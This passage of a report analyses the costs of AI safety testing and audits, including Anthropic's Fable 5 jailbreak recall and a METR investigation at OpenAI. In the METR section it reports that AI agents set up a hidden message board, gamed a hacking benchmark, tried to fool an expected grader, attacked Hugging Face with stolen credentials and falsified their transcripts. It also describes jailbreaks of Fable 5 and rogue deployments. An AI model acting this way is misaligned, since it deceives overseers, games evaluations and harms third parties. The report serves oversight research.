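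Anthropic retrained the classifiers over several rounds, using attacks from its automated system. Trajectory Labs had developed its Firefox jailbreak against an earlier version and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version, which is a rough indication of how much protection the later changes added. Some other faults needed only new standing instructions. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 58% of the time (±14 points) without such instructions. The rate was 96% on Claude.ai, where Anthropic had revised the instructions before launch. This was probably the cheapest repair in the cycle, but it doesn't cover businesses that build on the model and write their own instructions.

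Anthropic also used tests of the model's abilities to decide what the classifiers had to cover. In one, six biologists with doctorates each worked with a language-model specialist for 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist outscored all three pairs that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic concluded that the model was close to, but below, its threshold for help with novel biological weapons, and added classifiers that restrict advanced biology research. The participants' 192 hours would cost about $19,000 at $100 an hour, though leading specialists may charge much more. Anthropic also ran weapons-planning exercises with 15 people in biology and ten chemists, whose cost is unknown.

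METR tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would require more time, tests and information from Anthropic. How much METR spent on the evaluation is unknown.

Anthropic acknowledges that it put the classifiers' coverage ahead of their precision to launch sooner. In the cost formula, it accepted a higher running overhead for a shorter delay. On a test set of harmless but sensitive requests, Fable 5 refused 0.01% without standing instructions and 0.49% on Claude.ai. Those rates presumably exclude harmless requests that Opus 4.8 answered instead. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that at least 95% of early sessions ran entirely on Fable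 5, so in up to 5% of sessions, a weaker model than the customer had chosen answered at least one request. It is unknown how many of those diverted requests were harmless.

### Three days on sale

SecurityWeek reports that soon after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots and claimed to have bypassed the safeguards. A report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had far greater consequences. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the sequence. Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday, June 11, to describe a jailbreak its researchers had found, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes at 1 p.m. to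 take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat without giving details.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls. The Commerce Department now required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreign nationals living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this power before, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, later told Congress that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

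A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before release. If so, either Amazon found something the government's testers had missed, or officials applied a stricter standard after release. The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the controls. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) links them to suspicions that a group connected to China had gained access to Mythos 5, a problem that patching Fable 5's classifiers could not solve.

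Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and withdrew the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Customers had been able to use it for three days before losing access for a little over 18 days.

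Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but that figure covers only this one technique. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", though this is the company's summary of the government's tests. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak in July is more independent evidence, but FAR.AI used only fixed attacks.

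### The dispute over severity

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. They did not show a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models that Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

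Several security specialists agreed. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who read it and said that the researchers had asked for help that ordinary defenders need. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, says in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the findings do not appear unique to Anthropic's models. He organised an open letter against the restrictions, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it.

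The critics were more concerned with what the safeguards were protecting. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026) quotes a post by David Sacks, who had recently left his job as White House AI czar, saying that "Fable is Mythos with guardrails", so if the guardrails failed, people who should not have Mythos's abilities would get them. CyberScoop reported that officials thought foreign adversaries could get past the safeguards if American researchers could do so within days. The critics also objected to Anthropic's response. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports Sacks's account that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved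 to fix the fault or pause access instead of dismissing the fault as isolated.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that what Amazon obtained was not especially dangerous, but much weaker evidence about what else the technique could have obtained. If Amazon tried it only on easy-to-find flaws, weaker models would match the results even if the technique could also have revealed flaws that only Mythos can find. A trial on harder targets could settle this, but neither side appears to have published one.

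The exploit code is also harder to dismiss than the list of vulnerabilities. Anthropic's account of its cyber safeguards, published after it restored the model, sorts requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk, and the classifiers block much of that category only as a "safety margin", which Anthropic made larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. But the company lists developing exploits as high-risk and says it blocks attempts to generate them automatically. Moussouris and others reply that security teams routinely write such demonstrations to understand and repair flaws. Both descriptions can be accurate, and a classifier often cannot determine which applies from the request alone.

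On the published evidence, the jailbreak was minor and the recall was disproportionate. As Anthropic argued, withdrawing models over any narrow jailbreak would have removed every leading model from sale, and the UK institute's repeated universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 support that. The complaint about Anthropic's response is stronger, because a company that advertises a model's abilities as dangerous should expect a government to ask for a pause. But Anthropic could hardly have fixed the jailbreak immediately, because even a classifier built in an afternoon, like the one in its 2025 trial, can take days to deploy.

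### A scale for ranking jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak on four points:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or a large acceleration of experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
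- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential may score zero.

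The total gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if there is no quick fix, but they cannot lower it. A score of zero for capability gain ends the process at level 0, whatever the other scores would have been.

Anthropic illustrates the first point with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had gotten a model to find the flaw before any other tool could. The same output scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

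By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would also seem to score zero for capability gain, and the other three points would not matter. Officials who thought the technique gave access to Mythos would have scored it much higher. The scale would not have ended the dispute, but both sides would have seen that they disagreed about capability gain, which they could then have tested. The same gap in the evidence could affect scores on the present scale, because a broad, public technique that researchers have tried only on easy targets could receive level 0 until someone tries it on a hard one.

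Ranking could still save much repair work. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer receives 100 reports a month, of which ten deserve a repair. Assessing a report costs $1,000 and repairing a fault costs $50,000. Repairing everything costs $5 million a month, while assessing all the reports and repairing ten faults costs $600,000. The saving of $4.4 million depends on accurate ranking. If overlooking a serious jailbreak costs $10 million on average, one such mistake every two months would cost $5 million a month, more than the saving.

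Fewer patches would also mean fewer side effects for users. Anthropic admits that its new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so fixing a fault that the company considers minor has inconvenienced customers.

Anthropic has already begun to describe its models in terms of jailbreak severity. In June it said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. In the system card for Fable 5.1, the September successor, it instead reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. The new wording does not rule out serious jailbreaks below that level.

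### The patch and the outage

| Cost after release | What Anthropic disclosed | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Building and testing the patch | One new classifier, ready in under three weeks | Unknown; perhaps $1 million |
| Extra false alarms | An increase in coding and debugging, with no rate | Unknown |
| Lost access | A little over 18 days, for all customers | Inferable: $33 million for each 1% of revenue lost |
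| Keeping customers' data for 30 days | "Real costs" with customers | Unknown |
| Round-the-clock monitoring of jailbreak reports | A new team, size not given | Unknown; about $2 million a year per post |

The estimate for the patch is based on 50 people working full time for two weeks at $500,000 a year each. The estimate is probably high, given how quickly Anthropic built a classifier in 2025, although negotiations with the government also took up senior staff time.

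The estimate for lost access uses Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $184 million a day, or $3.3 billion over 18 days. The true loss might be a small share of that, because daily revenue was probably lower in June and customers could still pay for the company's other models. But the outage cost more than the patch if it reduced revenue by as little as 0.03%.

The outage also harmed customers in ways that do not appear in Anthropic's accounts. Companies that had begun to use Fable 5 had to switch models overnight, and the partners who used Mythos 5 to find flaws in critical software lost it for at least two weeks. Moussouris argued that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, in which case part of their loss would outlast the outage. It is doubtful that the public gained much if weaker models could already produce the same results. Schneier on Security's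 *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) objects more broadly that the danger comes from the general rise in AI capabilities, which restricting one model does nothing to stop.

Some of the new costs are permanent. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. At the same assumed salary, that comes to the $2 million in the table. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and safeguards, staff to work beside official testers, and computing power for their tests, but gave no amounts. According to the Center for AI Safety, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks itself, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

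### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a similar demand before its model reached the public. On June 26, at the government's request, it offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners to allow safety evaluations before a wider release, which followed in July. The reported reason was again cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, an official had told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models national security threats, because none exceeded the bar Mythos had set.

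The restriction delayed OpenAI's release, whereas Anthropic had to recall a model it had already released. A delay disrupts customers less, because they have not yet built anything on the new model, and it gives testers time to find faults before most attackers have access. OpenAI accepted the limited release as a short-term step but said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. The cost of the delay to OpenAI is unknown.

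## What METR's investigation at OpenAI cost

Most of the dollar figures for Claude Fable 5 are estimates because neither Anthropic nor its testers published their costs. METR published part of the cost of an investigation it carried out at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Three investigators spent six days at the company and used about $400,000 of computing to find out how a large group of AI agents had come to attack another business.

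### The attack on Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of what happened during an OpenAI test in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but the agents all fetched software from the same internal store. On July 8, some of them found they could leave each other messages there by creating folders with long names. About 1,200 agents joined the main message board, and by July 13 they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

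Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken through the specified flaw. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything, but they believed a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had set up no such grader, so the calculated flags would have earned full marks. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool the grader they expected, and on July 11 the search led them to attack Hugging Face for clues about the scoring. About 700 took part.

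Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were doing this. According to The Decoder, OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible at least a week after the first misbehaviour, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

### Six days on site

On July 29, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the attack, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they did. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, went to OpenAI that evening for what was planned as a single two-day visit. OpenAI invited them back for two more days in early August and two in mid-August because they had pointed out gaps in the data in their drafts.

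For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The sample therefore included many attackers but gave little evidence of how the other agents behaved. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen simply because the agent had used the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300 after overlaps. Until then, the investigators had not realised that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. They had thought it was a stage in a joint project.

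To estimate how much was still missing, they drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

Three people could not read this material in six days because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI's cyber classifiers interfered with this work at first, and the company had to give the investigators a version of the model without them, which an outsider with an ordinary account would not have had.

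The analysis agents were unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. About 5% of the attackers had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used for the analysis, so the investigators were relying on a model involved in the attack to describe it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any.

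The other 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model. The investigators could read what it had done, but OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident, so they could not query it to see whether it would do the same under changed conditions.

OpenAI also limited the scope of the investigation, which did not cover the message boards that agents had used in training since May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's safeguards or its planned repairs. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

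### The bill

METR took no fee. OpenAI gave it API credits, and it used roughly $400,000 worth, or about $67,000 a day and $300 per transcript. The opposite was true in Ofcom's fictional exercise, where people did most of the work and computing cost too little to count.

The money could have gone on reading the transcripts repeatedly. If the average transcript was five million tokens long and the model cost $3 per million tokens, reading all 1,300 transcripts once would take 6.5 billion tokens and cost about $20,000. At that rate, $400,000 would pay for about 20 readings. Each new question about the agents' behaviour, or check on an earlier answer, can require another reading.

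Processing speed mattered as well as money. OpenAI at first let the investigators process 40 million tokens a minute. At that rate, 20 readings would take 54 hours, longer than the entire visit as first planned. The company raised the limit to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third. At 400 million, the same work would take under five and a half hours.

The $400,000 covers only the computing. In the following table, salaries are an assumed $500,000 a year, which is probably high for a non-profit.

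| Cost | What METR disclosed | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the analysis | Free API credits | About $400,000 |
| Investigators' time on site | Three people, six days | Inferable: $35,000 |
| Analysis and writing between visits | Publication four weeks after the agreement | Inferable: $80,000 if all three worked full time |
| OpenAI's staff time | Nine researchers interviewed in some depth; staff also assembled data and reviewed drafts | Unknown |
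| Premises and equipment | Work on OpenAI's premises | Unknown |
| METR's own security | No figure for this investigation | Unknown |

Even assuming generous salaries, the computing cost more than three times as much as the investigators. But that figure values the computing at list price, and providing it presumably cost OpenAI less, unless the company had to turn away paying customers to make room.

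Security could be one of the larger missing costs. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to one of METR's accounts and used $600,000 worth of credits, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. That is more than METR used in the whole OpenAI investigation. The developer had given METR the credits free, the key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But an evaluator that holds a developer's secrets has to defend itself against much more skilled attackers, and it pays for that defense even when it has no investigation under way.

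### Why two months would cost over $10 million

In a proposal dated October 14, 2026, METR reportedly estimated that a rigorous two-month investigation would cost more than $10 million. At $67,000 a day, 60 days would cost about $4 million. Such an investigation would last ten times as long as the one at OpenAI and cost more than 25 times as much.

Much of the gap may come from using the six-day average. OpenAI had raised the investigators' limit tenfold, so they could spend far more per day by the end. If their spending rose in proportion to the limit, they spent about $129,000 a day on the third visit. Sixty days at that rate would cost $7.7 million.

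Salaries can't account for much of the rest. To add $6 million to the simple projection at the assumed salary, METR would have to employ 72 people for the two months, compared with the three it sent in July. A somewhat larger team is plausible, though, because the investigators could not check enough of what their analysis agents wrote.

A rigorous investigation would also cover harder questions. METR had earlier listed several that OpenAI's terms excluded: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. To answer them, investigators would have to run new experiments on the model and on versions saved during its training, and search records well beyond 1,300 transcripts. The tests that launched the attackers involved tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used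 the message board.

For METR, $10 million is a lot of money. In November 2025, its progress report to donors said that each of its main lines of research could use about $5 million well in 2026 (METR, 2025). METR has grown since, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, enough for seven such investigations if it did nothing else. The sum is small for a leading developer. Anthropic took in that much about every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. An evaluator can afford the work if the developer supplies the computing free, but then the company under investigation decides how extensive the investigation is.

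### A month across four companies

Earlier in the year, before anything had publicly gone wrong, METR had piloted a broader kind of assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the pilot, which had an assessment window from February 16 to March 16, and addresses the danger that AI agents inside a company might deliberately cause harm.

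The cost of the exercise is unknown. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and answered questions, including about how it used them. METR tested the models and surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI at work. It then wrote a private report for each company. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* says the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control over the public report, which appeared in May.

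METR (2026) concluded in its June progress report that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

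The July attack partly bore this warning out. The agents organised a large joint project that nobody had approved or noticed, though they were not a rogue deployment in the strict sense because OpenAI had launched them. The warning had been public for two months, but it evidently did not lead OpenAI to separate its agents from one another or to spot their message board in time.

A month-long review of four companies is suited to establishing roughly what agents can do and how closely anyone watches them. Reconstructing a single incident took six days of heavy computing, and the resulting account still left out the incident's origins in training. METR staff have also spent three weeks at a time attacking the internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, and found new vulnerabilities at both.

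### Too little time, and more to read

Pre-release testers often have even less time. The UK AI Security Institute could not finish its work on Fable 5 in about two days, and METR also wanted more time with the model.

The transcripts did not show when each action happened, and OpenAI told the investigators that it did not have enough time or computing to reconstruct this. The investigators needed this information to put the agents' actions in order, so they spent part of their second visit building a method to estimate the times. They checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI did retrieve.

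Computing costs are rising because AI models now produce much more for testers to read. In 2023, a tester typed a question to GPT-4 and read the reply. An agent in 2026 can work for days and leave a record that no person has time to read, so the tester must pay for a second model to read it. METR's computing for one incident cost at least twice what OpenAI apparently paid all of GPT-4's outside testers. Cheaper tokens would help, but developers also use them to run more agents for longer, which gives investigators more to read.

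### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who come in briefly after an incident lose time negotiating and learning where the data is, so several have argued for a standing presence. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, soon made a similar pledge. Companies that signed the White House accord that month also promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

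Anthropic began first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work and would publish the results of its risk assessments. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). At the assumed salary, six people cost $3 million a year, excluding computing. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to redact certain sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

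Anthropic used that power on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which measures how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that the redactions had happened and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of how far AI is speeding up the research.

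In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that include time for the company to fix a fault before the assessor publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay keeps attackers from using the fault before it is fixed, but it also lets the company announce the fault and the repair together. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

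Transluce, a non-profit research group, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides whether to grant requests for more access and pays for the computing, but it does not pay Transluce. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

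Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. On the same assumption, the team's salaries come to about $1 million. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's terms for publication and OpenAI's description of METR's assignment.

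| Evaluator | Staff and length | Access | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, since October | Similar to an employee's | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Unknown | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one very large training run | Unknown |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
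| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; number of staff unknown | A handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unknown | Models' internal signals | Goodfire will publish some findings as the work proceeds |

Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This restriction could greatly affect Apollo's findings, because investigators often learn most from engineers' candid remarks, and Apollo can use those only as leads until they are confirmed.

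NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise of "employee level" access. Mowshowitz agrees, but praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. He makes an exception for Goodfire, whose work will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers and looks to him like contract work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December 4, Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, possibly too much for Apollo to reach a firm finding.

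On the published terms, Anthropic's arrangement clearly gives more access, but OpenAI's may still produce something valuable. METR's assignment covers misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success), and METR is to set its own priorities within that run. This comes close to the question about training that OpenAI had excluded in August. Transluce also expects a broader assessment in early 2027, but has not settled the details with OpenAI.

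### Is METR independent enough?

SE Gyges (2026) answers the question *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. The essay appeared in September, a month before the six METR employees moved in. Gyges objects that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also work. SE Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from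 AI. An evaluator could be both too friendly with the companies' staff and too inclined to expect disaster from their products.

METR's main safeguards are that it takes no payment from a company for an independent assessment and that it reserves the right to tell readers when a company has made redactions and whether they affected METR's conclusions. It does accept free credits, and says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens. AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, similarly refuses cash and accepts credits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), and its head, Miles Brundage, has raised the idea of paying for audits from a fund that the whole industry contributes to.

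Such a fund would remove the link between a company's payment and its own audit. It could pay for salaries, security and computing on public models, but not for access to an unreleased model, which only the developer can grant. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Any evaluator that needs the company's models, data and credits to do its work falls somewhat short of operational independence.

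In their report on the Hugging Face attack, METR's investigators write that they were aware they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. Their concern was reasonable, since OpenAI had let them in voluntarily and, as Platformer points out, was under no obligation to publish so much detail. But bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compared embedded evaluators, do not have to worry about whether a bank will invite them back.

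There is also evidence that METR will contradict its hosts. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This was a mild disagreement that Anthropic could accept. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to keep training.

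SE Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. It can publish a warning but can't order a company to act on it, and more disclosure wouldn't change that. The complaint about staffing is also reasonable, since six people can't follow everything that happens at a company of Anthropic's size. The social ties seem a lesser problem as long as METR reports them and publishes unwelcome findings. The arrangement still has value, because without it the public would have only the company's own account.

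### What the money bought

Readers can compare the two kinds of account for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI published its own 37-page report, which drew partly on METR's work, on the same day as METR's 91-page report. OpenAI's report covers the whole incident, including the events before and after the attack, while METR's examines a single week in more detail. METR did not see OpenAI's report in advance and did not check its claims.

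The investigation corrected at least one important belief. METR found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how their tests were scored, since they could already calculate the answers. Early coverage had said they broke in to steal the answers. A developer that believed that coverage would hide its answers better, whereas METR's finding supports other repairs, such as removing the impossible tasks, keeping agents from seeing each other's activity in shared software, and telling them truthfully how their work will be scored.

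METR also found that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. The cases it found were small and obvious tests, but they mean that a monitor cannot assume that an agent's transcript is accurate. Some training methods also base the reward on the transcript, so a model that learned to falsify it could be rewarded for work it had not done.

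In the formula for total cost, the $400,000 counts entirely as the cost of finding faults, which did not by itself make a model safer. OpenAI still had to pay for repairs and for testing them. METR could not say whether OpenAI's remedies would work, because they were outside the agreed scope. It also identified only the immediate causes. It explained how agents with impossible tasks found each other and what they were trying to gain, but could not explain why training had produced models that noticed they were going beyond their assignment and carried on.

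The price was still low for what was at stake. If a similar attack in future would cause $1 billion of damage, spending $400,000 to prevent it is worthwhile as long as that lowers the chance of the attack by at least 0.04 percentage points. A $10 million investigation would need to lower the chance by at least one percentage point, and it might not do so if it stops before anyone has repaired and re-tested the system.

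## Audits under the White House accord, state law and the EU code

OpenAI gave METR access voluntarily. Governments have begun to set rules for outside checks, but most only require developers to publish documents about their safety work, not to have an outsider verify them. Publishing costs a developer much less than an audit, but the public must still rely on the developer's own account.

### What each regime requires

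California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on disclosure. Their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. California also requires a public report before each release, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Neither state requires developers to hire an outside evaluator. They only have to disclose whether they used one, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

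Legislators in New York and California had tried to require outside evaluation. New York's included it in the first version of the RAISE Act but removed it after fierce opposition. California's added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and then took it out. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that without outside verification, California may enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and many other contributors, defends SB 53 as a first step that produces evidence for later rules, but agrees that California needs a stronger system of outside assessment. The state has since passed two laws that set terms for verification organisations and create a register of AI auditors, but CIO Dive reports that audits there remain voluntary.

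Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. From January 1, 2028, large developers must retain an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. The audit report must explain every deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

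The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most powerful models but lets developers do this themselves. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how signatories will meet the Act's requirements, also requires them to use outside evaluators. According to CSIS, a signatory can skip the outside evaluator if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it cannot find adequate experts. Because of the second exception, the requirement could weaken when many developers need evaluators and there are too few.

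The White House accord of September 2026 covers six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the government announced no way to enforce it. The companies set deadlines on December 3. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company promised to set up its own safety-monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls, such as those that keep models out of systems they should not enter, must be in place by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

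| Regime | What the developer publishes | Outside audit or evaluation | How often | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | A plan and timetable for technical controls | Yes; auditor hired by December 31, 2026 | Not stated | Presumably the company |
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework and reports on new models | Optional; any use must be disclosed | No set interval | The developer, if it chooses an audit |
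| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework | Optional; any use must be disclosed | No set interval | The developer, if it chooses an audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety framework, reports on new models, redacted audit report | Yes | Every year from 2028 | The developer, which also pays a share of the state's administrative costs |
| EU code (voluntary) | Safety framework, sometimes redacted or summarised | Yes, with two exceptions | For each model, unless an exception applies | Presumably the developer |

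The accord has the earliest deadline and the loosest terms. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no fixed date to finish by. The published commitments also do not specify what the auditor may see, which standard it applies or whether anyone outside the company will read the result. OpenAI presents the four outside assessors it named in November as fulfilling its promises under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. A company could therefore meet the deadline with work it had already arranged.

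A company could also keep the findings private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an arrangement in which evaluators disclose only that a review took place, its purpose and its dates. This protects secrets and gives the public a little assurance, but outsiders cannot learn what the evaluators found or judge whether the company fixed any problems.

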